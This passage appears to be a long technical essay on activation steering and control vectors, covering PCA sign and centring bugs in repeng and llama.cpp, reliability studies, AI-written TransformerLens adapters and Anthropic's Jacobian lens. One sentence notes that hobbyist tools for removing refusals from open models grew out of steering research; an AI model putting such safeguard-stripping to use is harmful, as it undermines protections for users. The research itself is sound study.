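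Uncentred PCA can also fail. If the differences are $(3, 4)$, $(3, -4)$, $(3, 5)$ and $(3, -5)$, the squares add up to 36 for cheerfulness and 82 for formality, so the first component points along formality. The average is still $(3, 0)$. A few pairs with very large differences can dominate the average, but it's the only one of the three methods that points to cheerfulness in all of these examples.

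PCA also doesn't determine the sign of the direction. The expression $(d_i \cdot v)^2$ is the same for $v$ and $-v$, so $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ are equally good answers. Unless the program checks which one points toward happy text, a positive strength may make the model's output sad.

### The original code and repeng

Panda Guard, a collection of defences for language models, includes an adapted copy of the original repository's code. A comment at the top of the file, *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* (Floyed, 2024), credits the original. The PCA class subtracts the average, takes the first component, and then sets the sign by checking whether the positive text in each group usually has the highest or the lowest score along that direction. The file also has a class that subtracts the average of the negative examples from the average of the positive ones, and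 another that returns random directions as a baseline.

Centring looks like a mistake after the example above, but it may not have been one in the original. To set the sign, the code looks up where the positive text is in each group, which it would not need to do if the positive text always came first. Suppose the order is mixed, so that the program sometimes subtracts happy from sad. Reversing the second and fourth pairs of the example gives

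$(3, 1), \quad (-3, 1), \quad (3, 2), \quad (-3, 2)$

The mood differences now cancel, so the average difference is $(0, 1.5)$. Centring subtracts only this average, and the first component is $(1, 0)$. When the pairs are in mixed order, centred PCA finds the trait and the label check corrects the sign.

repeng took some of its code from the original repository, as its readme acknowledges, but it subtracts in a fixed order. bamdad, in *Two bugs in repeng*, describes its default method, `pca_diff`, as centred PCA on the positive activation minus the negative one. In that order, centring removes the average difference, which is usually the best estimate of the trait.

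bamdad ran into this while building vectors for a study. The positive prompt was always "Tell me about oceans." and the negative prompts named a list of other things. With a constant positive activation $h^{+}$, centring gives

$d_i - \bar{d} = (h^{+} - h_i^{-}) - (h^{+} - \bar{h}^{-}) = \bar{h}^{-} - h_i^{-}$

where the bars mark averages. The activation for oceans has dropped out entirely, and PCA can only find the way in which the other topics differ from one another. bamdad's measurements agree with the algebra. The vector from repeng had a cosine similarity of 1.000, ignoring sign, with the first component of the negative prompts alone, at every layer. When bamdad split the data in half and made a vector from each half, the two had a similarity of roughly 0.1 to 0.4. Vectors from the averages reached about 0.98.

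bamdad limits the claim to sets with a constant positive prompt. In Vogel's sets both prompts change with the ending, and the vectors in the post clearly do something. The likeliest explanation is the one in the second example above: an instruction to act happy affects some unfinished replies more than others, and this variation survives centring. Vogel's habit of cutting each statement at many points may help, because the effect of the instruction probably changes as the reply gets longer. A user can find out by computing the average as well and taking the cosine similarity of the two directions. A value near 1 or −1 means that the choice of method hardly matters for that trait.

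The second bug in bamdad's post is that repeng produces a different vector each time it runs on the same prompts. repeng leaves the choice of PCA algorithm to scikit-learn, a standard Python library, which uses a fast approximation for activations with more than 500 entries. The approximation starts from random numbers, and repeng doesn't keep them the same between runs. Vectors for strong traits hardly change, but for weak or abstract traits the similarity between two runs fell to between 0.52 and 0.90. bamdad reported both problems on GitHub and proposed a one-line change that makes the library use the exact algorithm.

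### llama.cpp

llama.cpp is a program that runs language models on ordinary computers. It uses quantised models, whose weights are stored at low precision to save memory. In March 2024 it gained support for control vectors through a pull request from Vogel. repeng's readme tells users to train a vector in Python, export it to a file, and load the file into llama.cpp with a quantised version of the model at any precision. Making the vector still took Python and enough memory for the larger model, but applying one took only a downloaded file and a laptop.

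Users began to share such files. The user trollkotze published control vectors on Hugging Face for the model Miqu. On 19 March, in ChuckMcSneed's *Patches for llama.cpp and repeng*, another user asked for the modified software behind them.

llama.cpp then added a tool for making control vectors without Python, on 15 June 2024 according to the file dates in *cvector-generator* (2024). A contributor called ngxson wrote it with Christian Zhou-Zheng. The tool's readme, in the copy of llama.cpp kept by the Linux distribution Debian, links to an issue titled "Generate control vector using llama.cpp" and to the pull request that followed. The user puts one set of prompts, such as happy ones, in a text file and the contrasting set, such as sad ones, in another, with one prompt per line, then runs a single command. The generator works directly on a quantised model, so people who could only fit that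 smaller version in memory could now do the whole job at home.

The notes in *Add `cvector-generator` example* describe some false starts, including an early version that produced a file llama.cpp accepted as a control vector but that made the model write gibberish. Several notes and comments refer to "the Python implementation" as the example to follow, and one is a reminder to copy its way of cutting endings short. That implementation is almost certainly repeng, since Vogel's post describes the same trick.

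In spite of this, the generator's method differs from repeng's in three ways. It doesn't centre the differences. It finds the first component by power iteration, which starts with a random vector and repeatedly multiplies it by the matrix $M = \sum_i d_i d_i^{\top}$, scaling the result back to length 1 each time. For the four differences in the first example,

$M = \begin{pmatrix} 36 & 0 \\ 0 & 10 \end{pmatrix}$

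A vector that starts at $(0.6, 0.8)$ becomes $(0.94, 0.35)$ after one step and $(0.99, 0.10)$ after two. Each step shrinks the formality part by a factor of 3.6 relative to the mood part, so the vector soon converges to $(1, 0)$. The program allows 1,000 steps by default.

llama.cpp's generator also uses more of each prompt than repeng, which records activations only at the last token. The generator subtracts one prompt's activations from the other's at every position and discards the rows that are zero. The two prompts have identical activations up to the first word that differs, because in this kind of model activations depend only on the current and earlier tokens. Every position from that word on contributes a difference, so long endings count for more than short ones.

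Finally, the sign of each direction the generator produces is random. Power iteration ends at $v$ or $-v$, whichever is closer to its random starting point. If the happy direction $v$ were $(0.7, -0.7)$, a start at $(0.9, 0.3)$ would lead to $v$ and a start at $(0.3, 0.9)$ would lead to $-v$. The program draws the start from the computer's clock and treats each layer separately, so one layer of the same file may push towards happiness while the next pushes towards sadness. No single strength setting can correct that.

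The developers revised the generator ten days after its release. The change, *cvector*, added averaging as an alternative to principal component analysis (PCA). Averaging produces a vector that always points from the negative prompts to the positive ones. One commit, "fix inverted vector", also tried to correct the sign of the principal component, but a later one, "remove inverted pca hotfix", removed that fix. The final code has a comment that the output is "randomly inverted", with a link to a solution. PCA remained the default, so users of that version who wanted a predictable direction had to know to add `--method mean`.

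The same revision replaced the shared endings with complete example dialogues. In one pair, the happy reply is about having the best day ever, and the sad one is about a heart drowning in sorrow. The two texts now have different words at the same position, so the difference between their activations reflects vocabulary and grammar as well as mood. The program pads the shorter text with spaces, which adds more irrelevant differences. The supplied files have only four pairs, too few for these differences to cancel out reliably. The pairs are meant as examples, but anyone who runs the generator without writing their own prompts gets a vector made from them.

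| Code | Activations used | Direction | Sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original repository, as Floyed adapted it | Those the caller supplies | Centred first component by default; average as an option | From labels |
| repeng's `pca_diff` | Last token | Centred first component of positive minus negative | Positive strength follows the positive prompts, according to Vogel |
| llama.cpp, default method in June 2024 | Every position that differs | Uncentred first component | Random |
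| llama.cpp, `--method mean` | Every position that differs | Average | Positive minus negative |

All four produce what a user could fairly call a control vector from contrasting prompts. To make the same vector, someone else would also need to know the method, the token positions, the layers and the prompts, and for PCA, how the average and the sign were handled.

llama.cpp's support for control vectors also had gaps on the other side, where the program applies them. The code that builds each type of model had to include the addition step separately, and some of it didn't. An issue led to a repair that llama.cpp's history describes as fixing Command R, then Qwen2, then every model. Until then, a user could load a cheerful vector into one of those models and get its usual tone, with the vector having no effect at any strength. The obvious conclusion would have been that the vector was bad.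 The gap reappeared as developers added new models, and NewReleases' *github ggml-org/llama.cpp b8416* lists another round of missing support, this time including Qwen3.5.

On 2 May 2025 the project moved the generator from its examples folder to its tools folder, along with other programs for end users, according to the dates in *cvector-generator*. Debian's unstable branch includes the generator in its llama.cpp package. Debian's *cvector-generator.cpp* still offers the same two methods and uses every position that differs.

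### Chat interfaces

llama.cpp users set a control vector's strength when they start the program, and have to restart it to change the setting. In December 2024, a user who wrote fiction with several control vectors asked for a way to change their strengths while the server was running. The user said they had already built a web page with a slider for each vector, but every adjustment still required a restart. Good First Issue lists the request as open.

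saklas, which the programmer a9lim created on 9 April 2026, removes that delay for people who run models from Hugging Face. According to its readme in ecosyste.ms' *saklas*, a user can type `/steer 0.4 calm` during a chat, nudge the strength with the arrow keys, and compare the steered answer with an ordinary one. A monitor scores every generated word for traits such as warmth and formality. saklas can also act as a server for existing chat programs, so their users don't need to see any of the machinery. It had three stars when the index last recorded it, so it's a better example of how easy steering has become than of what most hobbyists use.

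Users don't have to write prompts either. For a trait outside the built-in set, the model generates nine situations in which the trait would show and writes five contrasting pairs for each, 45 in all. But this brings back the problem with signs. When one end of the scale is much more specific than the other, the model sometimes swaps the two, and the finished vector points the wrong way. The error is in the labels, not in PCA, so a label check like the one in the original code would confirm it. According to the readme, users should inspect the file of generated statements.

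saklas also limits what a strong vector can do to the activations. After adding the vector, it scales the result back to the original length:

$h \leftarrow \lVert h \rVert \, \dfrac{h + \alpha v}{\lVert h + \alpha v \rVert}$

If $h = (0, 5)$ and the addition is $(5, 0)$, the sum is $(5, 5)$, with a length of 7.1. Scaling it back to length 5 gives $(3.5, 3.5)$. The activation has turned by 45 degrees without getting longer. Keeping the length fixed matters because later blocks add their outputs to the same stream, and those outputs would have less effect next to an unusually long vector. Text still breaks down when the turn is too large. According to the readme, strengths of 0.3 to 0.6 produce steered but coherent text, and anything above 0.8 produces gibberish.

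The readme is less exact about which variant of PCA saklas uses. It mentions a singular value decomposition of the differences, a standard way to compute principal components, but doesn't specify whether saklas centres the differences first.

According to the saklas readme, the vector for creative as opposed to conventional writing had a similarity of 0.78 with the vector for invented as opposed to factual content on a small Gemma 4 model. The readme's conclusion is that the model represents the two in similar directions, but the similarity may come partly from the example sentences used to build the vectors. Saklas's own pipeline generated these sentences, and those meant to sound creative may well contain more invented details. A set of factual but imaginative sentences would help to separate the two explanations.

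### Influence in the other direction

So far the method has mostly flowed from researchers to hobbyists. Written records also show influence in the other direction, though mainly on software. The developers linked the generator to an earlier request for one. The complaint about Command R led to a fix for every model that llama.cpp supported. The writer who asked for adjustable strengths also recalls from the change log that the scaling of control vectors inspired a similar control for LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's style or skills. That account is second-hand but specific enough to check.

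saklas acknowledges its debts openly. Its readme credits Zou and colleagues for the method and repeng as the well-known implementation, and the program can install files in repeng's format, including a collection of vectors for creative writing. The file format may be the most lasting thing that repeng and llama.cpp gave hobbyists, because it lets one person make a vector and another use it in different software.

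There is less evidence that repeng influenced research. Its page on PyPI, the main index of Python packages, includes a request that academic users cite both the library and the paper it builds on, and saklas includes a similar request. Such a citation would show that a researcher used the code, but not that a hobbyist's discovery changed how researchers work. bamdad's post comes closer to showing that kind of influence. It describes a study that used a hobbyists' library, whose hidden centring step produced meaningless vectors. The user went back to averaging, which bamdad notes the research papers had recommended for that kind of contrast.

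In other cases, two methods are similar but no record links them. In a Hugging Face discussion, a hobbyist who combined several control vectors proposed adding them in a way that acts more like a rotation, so that the activations wouldn't grow too long and turn the output into gibberish. saklas does something very similar when it restores the activations' original length. Its author may have read the discussion, but anyone who increases the steering strength until the text becomes incoherent could find the same fix.

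Vogel's post made a similar prediction, that extracting clean features first and running PCA on those might allow stronger steering without breaking the text. saklas now has an experimental version of this, which uses SAELens to load released sparse autoencoders. The hybrid method mentioned earlier is related, since it selects features before building a steering vector. Neither shows signs of coming directly from Vogel's suggestion. Researchers were becoming more interested in sparse features at the time, and Vogel took the idea from Anthropic's work on them. By February 2025, there was enough research on representation engineering for Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues to publish *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), which they describe as the first comprehensive survey. A later researcher could therefore have found such an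 idea in many places other than a blog post.

Hobbyists and researchers also differ in how they check a vector. Vogel read the text each vector produced, which quickly exposes a reversed sign or excessive strength. The LessWrong forum post *evaluating hidden directions on the utility dataset* instead tests whether each direction correctly separates held-out pairs of examples. It compares several methods, including PCA and a trained classifier, orients every direction the same way before scoring it, and uses the average result of ten random directions as a baseline. A hobbyist could easily run a similar test by setting aside twenty pairs of happy and sad examples and counting how many the vector orders correctly. A score near twenty supports the vector, a score near zero means its sign is reversed, and a score near ten means it has probably picked up something other than mood. This count would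 have caught both the random signs in llama.cpp and the oceans vector that was unrelated to oceans, though good separation doesn't guarantee good steering.

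## Changes made without review: forks, patches and AI-written code

The software behind the Miqu control vectors was shared as a folder of files, not as a pull request. trollkotze uploaded the repeng part to *miqu-control-vectors* in a single commit, which contains an extraction script, a file of prompts and short instructions for copying the files into a user's own copy of repeng. No maintainer of repeng had to approve the upload. Users also have to work out for themselves how the new code differs from the old, which a pull request would have shown line by line.

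Most of these changes leave even less of a trace because people make them in a private fork or a notebook. They can alter the steering strength, the layers steered, how the code extracts a direction, the precision of the model's weights, or the programming language.

### Strength and layers

The note in the folder discloses one change. repeng's original emotion example used unequal scales for the two directions, such as −2.0 and +1.5, and trollkotze set them to −1.0 and +1.0 "just for standardization". Users who expect the original scales would get half the strength in one direction and two-thirds in the other, and might conclude that the vectors are weak. Reading the note lets them correct for this with one multiplication.

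Copying a strength from one model to another is riskier. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) points out that the length of residual-stream vectors varies a lot with depth and between model families, so the same strength can be negligible in one place and overwhelming in another. Its remedy is a relative strength,

$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert\, \hat{v}$

where $\hat{v}$ has length 1, so that $\alpha = 0.1$ always adds a tenth of the activation's own length.

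This helps, but steering strengths still aren't fully interchangeable. In *Steering Under Compression*, Bhandari and Wade (2026) steered four models towards longer or shorter reasoning and counted the replies that never ended or kept repeating. The last column below divides each model's highest safe strength by the typical length of an activation at the steered layer.

| Model | Length of activation | Highest strength with almost no failures | Ratio |
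|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 8 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.4 | 4 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 267.1 | 40 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 403.3 | 200 | 0.50 |

The raw limits differ by a factor of 50 and the relative ones by a factor of about six. For this behaviour, a relative strength of 0.4 would work for Llama and Gemma but break Qwen. Steering towards shorter reasoning had almost no usable range in any of the models. It shortened replies by 12 to 30 per cent at best, and slightly stronger steering produced empty ones.

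Researchers can check for damage by counting failures at a range of steering strengths, but the test has to be sensitive to the steering. Bhandari and Wade first used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and accuracy stayed flat at every strength. They were steering only the last token, and each answer comes from a single step, so the steering vector acted once per question. When they steered every token, accuracy fell from 80 to 36 per cent.

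Default settings can also make a method look worse than it is. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested function vectors on up to 36 models and 11 tasks, such as naming a country's capital. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with worked examples. Adding it to a prompt without examples should make the model do the task. With the original settings for the number of heads and the vector's strength, 20 per cent of model-task combinations reached 90 per cent of the accuracy that five worked examples give. Searching over both settings raised the share to 52 per cent. The team tried every layer in both cases, and the best layer varied widely.

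Someone who can't run such a search can at least narrow down which layers to try. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) computes a score for each layer, called linear accessibility, and the score's peak correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect across five models. Steering had no effect when the concept was present in the activations but not aligned with the model's output.

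### The way the code extracts the direction

repeng and llama.cpp's generator read activations at different tokens. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *Where Steering Signals Come From*, tested this kind of choice on three chat models. They kept the steering step the same and changed only the text and the token positions that supplied the activations. The targets included mentioning a given object, writing in a given style and refusing requests. A reply counted as a success only if it showed the behaviour and remained readable.

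| Text that supplies the activations | Last token | Average over all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction and question | 0.476 | 0.333 |
| Instruction, question and answer | 0.248 | 0.426 |
| Answer alone | 0.216 | 0.198 |

Ye and colleagues attribute the pattern to when the activation is taken. Just before an answer, it contains the model's preparation for the behaviour, and afterwards it mostly records what the model has already written. Replacing the last token with an average therefore lowers scores if the prompts stop before the answer and raises them if the prompts include it, so a programmer can't judge the change from the code alone. The ranking also depends on the model, since averaging over the instruction, question and answer worked slightly better than the top-left option on Qwen. All of these scores use the best layer and strength the team found, so a user with fixed settings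 can expect lower ones.

Two very different vectors can also work equally well. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, built vectors for 36 behaviours of Llama 2 7B Chat from seven types of prompt. For the same behaviour, vectors from different prompt types pointed in distinct directions, but they performed about equally well overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same behaviours. A low cosine similarity between an old vector and a new one shows that the extraction has changed, but not that it has got worse. Braun found two better signs of a reliable vector: the activation differences from individual prompt pairs point in similar directions, and the positive and negative activations separate clearly along the vector.

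A new method can also turn out to be nearly the same as the old one. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, examined CHaRS, a steering method that the study uses to make models less toxic. CHaRS sorts toxic and non-toxic activations into clusters, matches the clusters, and moves each token by a weighted mix of the resulting shifts. If toxic cluster $i$ contains a share $p_i$ of the examples and has the shift $D_i$, then

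$\sum_i p_i D_i = \Delta$

where $\Delta$ is the ordinary difference between the two averages. Take toxic clusters at 0 and 4 on a line, with shares of 0.75 and 0.25, and non-toxic clusters at 10 and 6 with the same shares. Matching 0 with 10 and 4 with 6 gives shifts of 10 and 2. Sending both clusters to the non-toxic average, 9, gives shifts of 9 and 5. The weighted average is 8 either way, which is also the difference between the overall averages of 9 and 1.

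With the default settings of the CHaRS code, the mix for each token stays close to those shares, so the method is almost the same as adding $\Delta$. Makarov found the two statistically equivalent in all eight tests, within 10 per cent for toxicity and 2 per cent for perplexity, a measure of fluency. At one steering strength, about half of the prompts got identical continuations. Other settings left 37 to 39 per cent less toxicity than $\Delta$ on Gemma 2 2B, and 51 to 61 per cent less on Granite 3.1 2B, an IBM model. Two other toxicity classifiers confirmed the gain on Granite, but only one of them did on Gemma. When Makarov restored a single default, which blurs the matching of the clusters, strong steering destroyed the text. Two people who report using CHaRS could therefore get very different results. Each could see what CHaRS adds by also running the plain difference of averages.

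### Compressed models

Hobbyists usually run quantised models, and many apply a steering vector extracted from the full-precision version. Bhandari and Wade extracted new vectors from each compressed model and compared them with the full-precision ones. The cosine similarity was 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 at 4 bits, so the directions barely changed. They also measured how much accuracy the models lost on school mathematics problems when steering changed the sentiment of their text by the same amount. At 8 bits, the loss differed from the full-precision loss by 0.010, within the 0.03 margin they had set for equivalence. The 4-bit result was inconclusive.

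Compression sometimes did more damage than steering. Without steering, Mistral 7B solved 54.5 per cent of the mathematics problems at full precision and 36.5 per cent at 4 bits. A user who tested a steering vector only on the 4-bit model could easily blame the vector for the loss caused by compression. First running the compressed model without steering would prevent that mistake.

Makarov tested the transfer that hobbyists rely on by fitting CHaRS, with the better settings, to a full-precision model and applying it to a 4-bit model. This added no significant toxicity compared with refitting the method. The confidence intervals rule out an increase of more than 14 per cent of the toxicity that remains after plain steering. The result is reassuring, but it covers only two small models and one behaviour. Other interpretability methods may be more fragile. According to *Same Predictions, Different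 Reasons* (2026), a quantised model's classification accuracy is not a reliable sign that explanations of its decisions have stayed the same.

### Rewrites in another language

When llama.cpp's developers rewrote the Python recipe in C++, the new program produced vectors with random signs and used different tokens. A direct comparison would have shown both differences. The tester gives both programs the same model and prompts, then computes the cosine similarity of their vectors at each layer, keeping its sign. A value near −1 means the vector is reversed, while a value near 0 means the programs are measuring different things.

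Rewriting a method can also expose a mistake in the original. Da Silva and colleagues reimplemented DoLa, which tries to make a model more truthful by comparing its final predictions with those of an earlier layer. For a word to which these layers give probabilities $q_L$ and $q_P$, the score is

$\log \dfrac{q_L}{q_P}$

The original evaluation added up DoLa's scores over all the words of an answer as if they were log probabilities. A log probability is never above zero, so an extra word can never raise an answer's total. DoLa's score is positive whenever the final layer gives the word a higher probability than the earlier layer does. At 0.5 per word, a four-word answer gets 2 and an equally good eight-word answer gets 4. The evaluation had left out the step that converts the scores back into probabilities.

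On one measure of truthfulness, Llama 7B scored 0.41 without DoLa. The original paper reported a score of 0.64 with DoLa, which fell to 0.52 after the correction, still a substantial gain. But of the nine other models Da Silva and colleagues tried, only Pythia improved much.

### How reliable steering is without any changes

An unreviewed change is harder to detect if the method already gives uneven results. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured how uneven steering results are on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, using Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. For each question, they steered the model at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5, recorded how strongly it preferred the intended answer, and fitted a line to preference against strength. The slope shows how well steering works. If the preference goes from −2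 to 0.5 to 3 as the strength goes from −1 to 0 to 1, the slope is 2.5. A negative slope means that the vector pushes the model away from the intended answer.

In several of the 40 sets, almost half of the questions had a negative slope, even when the average was positive. A user who tries three prompts after changing the code could therefore see an improvement or a failure that the change didn't cause. The steering vectors usually still worked when instructions were added to the prompt, but less well, and for some behaviours they failed.

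Part of the unevenness came from the answer labels. The team had balanced the labels, making the intended answer "A" as often as "B", but some vectors still steered the model much better towards one letter than the other. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested this by building a vector with one assignment of letters to answers and then reassigning the letters. On a dataset of judgements about social norms, the vector moved the model more towards the old letter than towards the old meaning. A part of the vector with 15.4 per cent of its squared length retained 96.3 per cent of this effect. A vector can therefore pass its original test while doing little more than favouring an answer label, and swapping the labels is a quick way to check for this.

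Free text is a more demanding test. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. A language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The score is the harmonic mean of the ratings, so ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0. Each method used the steering strength that scored best on half of the instructions and was then scored on the other half.

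| Method | Average score (0 to 2) |
|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for detecting and steering a concept | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.165 |
| PCA on differences between random pairs | 0.127 |
| PCA on positive examples | 0.105 |

The lower rows matter most to someone editing an extraction script. The difference of averages scored about twice as high as either form of PCA on the same data. The comparison didn't include repeng's own method, so the table doesn't show how well it would do. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) also found in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* that prompting did better than editing activations, which often made the text less coherent. They used four models, ten simple topics such as coffee and chess, and 210 open-ended prompts.

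In *Steering LLMs?*, a reply to AxBench, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) changed how sparse autoencoder features are labelled. They matched features in Gemma 2 9B with the tags that users put on Stack Exchange posts, kept the 50 best matches, and chose a steering strength for each feature from 20 values. On several of the forums, steering with these features worked nearly as well as LoRA but worse than prompting.

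The two studies don't measure quite the same thing. AxBench sampled its concepts from Neuronpedia's list, while Jørgensen and Hansen selected the features that looked most promising. Prompting also scored higher with their labels, probably because a topic such as "baseball" is easier to work into a reply. They write that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but the AxBench paper describes choosing a strength for every concept. Jørgensen and Hansen's result still shows that well-chosen features can steer well, and that sparse autoencoders had looked much worse partly because of poor labels, which most users take from Neuronpedia.

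### AI-written code

In the April 2026 release announcement for TransformerLens 3.0, Larson described a planned tool that would use Claude to draft a TransformerBridge adapter from the name of a Hugging Face architecture. A contributor would then finish the draft. Larson hopes to eventually fully automate adapter creation.

Contributors already submit AI-written adapters. One pull request to TransformerLens in 2026 added more than 25 architectures, with commit messages that list Claude Fable 5 as co-author. The work also uncovered old faults in the library, including parts of the bridge that were stuck in training mode, which made results change from run to run for any model with dropout above zero. A test model for ByteDance's Seed-OSS exposed this fault because its dropout was set to 0.1.

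Adapters suit automated tests because the Hugging Face model already provides the correct output, and a wrong constant changes the adapter's numbers whether a person or an AI wrote it. According to TransformerLens' *Architecture Adapter Creation Guide*, the library's verification script scores how well the adapter matches the Hugging Face model, in up to four phases. Larson says every new adapter goes through this script as part of the pull request.

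Tests written by the same author as the code are weaker evidence. The guide warns against tests that put a value into a stand-in object and check that the same value comes out, because they pass whatever the adapter does. The pull request includes a better test, for the FalconMamba model. It hides a normalisation step and checks that the error rises from about 0.0000002 to more than 0.001, which shows that the step matters and that the test can detect its absence.

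The guide also lists points that contributors should check by eye: the order of operations, the numerical precision inside the softmax, and code that runs only under certain conditions. A comparison can miss conditional code if its inputs don't meet those conditions. Some architectures also skip part of the comparison. According to a code comment in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/model_bridge/architecture_adapter.py*, an adapter can opt out of single phases or all four, for instance because the model isn't a transformer. The comment cites a plan to close this gap, but the file is in `~/.claude/plans`, a folder on a developer's own computer, where other contributors can't read it.

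Users can load an adapter from an outside package without a pull request and with "no fork required", according to TransformerLens' *External Architecture Adapter Registration*. This is convenient for unusual or private models, but it leaves the comparison with Hugging Face to the package's author.

AI-written experiments are harder to test than adapters, because there is no reference program to compare their output against. Makarov discloses that Claude wrote and debugged experiment and analysis code for the CHaRS study. That code can be checked in at least one case, because the mathematics requires it to return exactly $\Delta$ when there is a single cluster. Coding agents can also copy documentation errors, such as the outdated `output[0]` in NNsight's guide, into every project they work on.

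### Merge review and peer review

Maintainers who review a pull request read the code and see the test results, while peer reviewers read the paper and usually don't run any code. DoLa's scoring error passed peer review at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, although a one-line test checking that the probabilities add up to 1 would have caught it.

Merge review can accept code that runs without testing how well its method works. llama.cpp's developers merged a default method that they knew could reverse a vector, and the code ran without errors. A peer reviewer would probably have asked how the vectors compared with plain averages or random directions, which would have shown how much the reversed signs matter.

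Some errors are likely to escape both, so authors need their own audits. Bhandari and Wade found that their program for reading numerical answers had marked correct answers as wrong. Because they had saved every reply, they could rescore them all without rerunning the models. The correction changed 1,644 scores and restored a Llama run that their rules had excluded.

Da Silva and colleagues complain that much interpretability research still appears in blog posts, with exciting results and little formal evaluation. But the logit lens, which DoLa depends on, came from a blog post, and the peer-reviewed DoLa paper tested only one family of models. Informal changes have the advantage of speed. For example, llama.cpp gained control vectors within two months of repeng's creation. Hobbyists' tools for removing refusals from open models also grew out of published steering research.

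Informal users also try combinations that no research team would plan to test, and some of them report what breaks. These users reported the missing support for Command R, the padding differences and repeng's meaningless oceans vector. Such reports can't show how often a method works, because people who get a good result rarely file an issue, but they are a good source of failures to test under controlled conditions.

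## The Jacobian lens: outside tests of a laboratory's method in 2026

On 6 July 2026 Anthropic published the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, a new way of reading activations. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the company released reference code with the paper, set up a demonstration with Neuronpedia, and invited commentaries from outside experts. Anyone with an open model could therefore test the method at once. By November, outsiders had rerun, rewritten and modified it, and one had reported that it fails on GPT-2.

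### How the lens works

The logit lens decodes a middle layer with the same unembedding as the final layer, so it makes sense only if both layers store a word in the same direction. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) called its results useful but often brittle, and introduced the tuned lens, which adds trained corrections.

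Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, compute their correction from derivatives instead. They ask how much each number in the final activation would change if a number in the current activation changed slightly. The answers form a square table called a Jacobian. They average it over positions and 1,000 prompts:

$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{prompt}}\left[\dfrac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$

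Here $\ell$ is the layer, $t$ is the position of the activation, and $t'$ is the same position or any later one. To read an activation, the lens multiplies it by this matrix and then applies the model's own final normalisation and unembedding:

$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$

Suppose activations have two entries, and the unembedding takes the score for "spider" from the first and the score for "web" from the second. A middle layer holds $h = (1, 3)$, and the average Jacobian there is

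$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Jh = (6, 1)$

If we ignore normalisation, the J-lens ranks "spider" first, while the logit lens, which decodes $(1, 3)$ directly, ranks "web" first. If $J$ is the identity matrix, then $Jh = h$ and the J-lens is the same as the logit lens.

Because the J-lens counts effects on later words as well as the next one, it lists words that an activation makes the model more likely to say at some point, not necessarily next. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026) gives the example of a sentence about Michael Jordan. At the word "Jordan", the model already retrieves "basketball", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. A lens that counts effects on later words is more likely to detect it.

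The same matrix can also be used to edit activations. Each row of $W_U J_\ell$ corresponds to one word, and a researcher can swap an activation's coordinates along two of these rows. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers 8, and "spider" appears in the lens partway through the layers. Swapping the "spider" and "ant" coordinates changes the answer to 6.

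Gurnee and colleagues go further and conclude that J-lens directions form a workspace that the model uses for reporting and reasoning. In one test they split the vector for a concept into a part built from these directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, but swapping it moved the new concept into the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remainder, scaled to the same size.

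Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that the lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and that its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. They found the logit lens quite useful too, though less reliable in earlier layers.

### Nanda's replication on Qwen

Nanda, who created TransformerLens, now leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team. Nanda's was the only invited commentary from someone who works on model internals in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). The other commentators are neuroscientists and researchers on AI consciousness. Anthropic sent an advance draft, and Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built their own lens for Qwen 3.6 27B.

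They used 25 prompts of 128 tokens each, mostly from the Pile, a public text collection. They took derivatives of the next-to-last layer instead of the last, and left out the first four tokens of each prompt because their activations are unusually large. They also had to write new test questions suited to a weaker model.

| Test | Result on Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|
| Swapping the item that the model has silently chosen | Weak but positive effect |
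| Asking the model to hold a concept in mind while it does something else | Moderate success |
| Finding the English word behind a prompt in another language | Replicated, for both reading and swapping |
| Finding the correct form of a misspelled word | Replicated |
| Finding a concept that a passage suggests but doesn't name | Low scores, which Nanda counts as a success |
| Two-step factual questions | Some effect, but swapping the final answer worked better |
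| Planned rhymes | Failed |
| Arithmetic | Failed |

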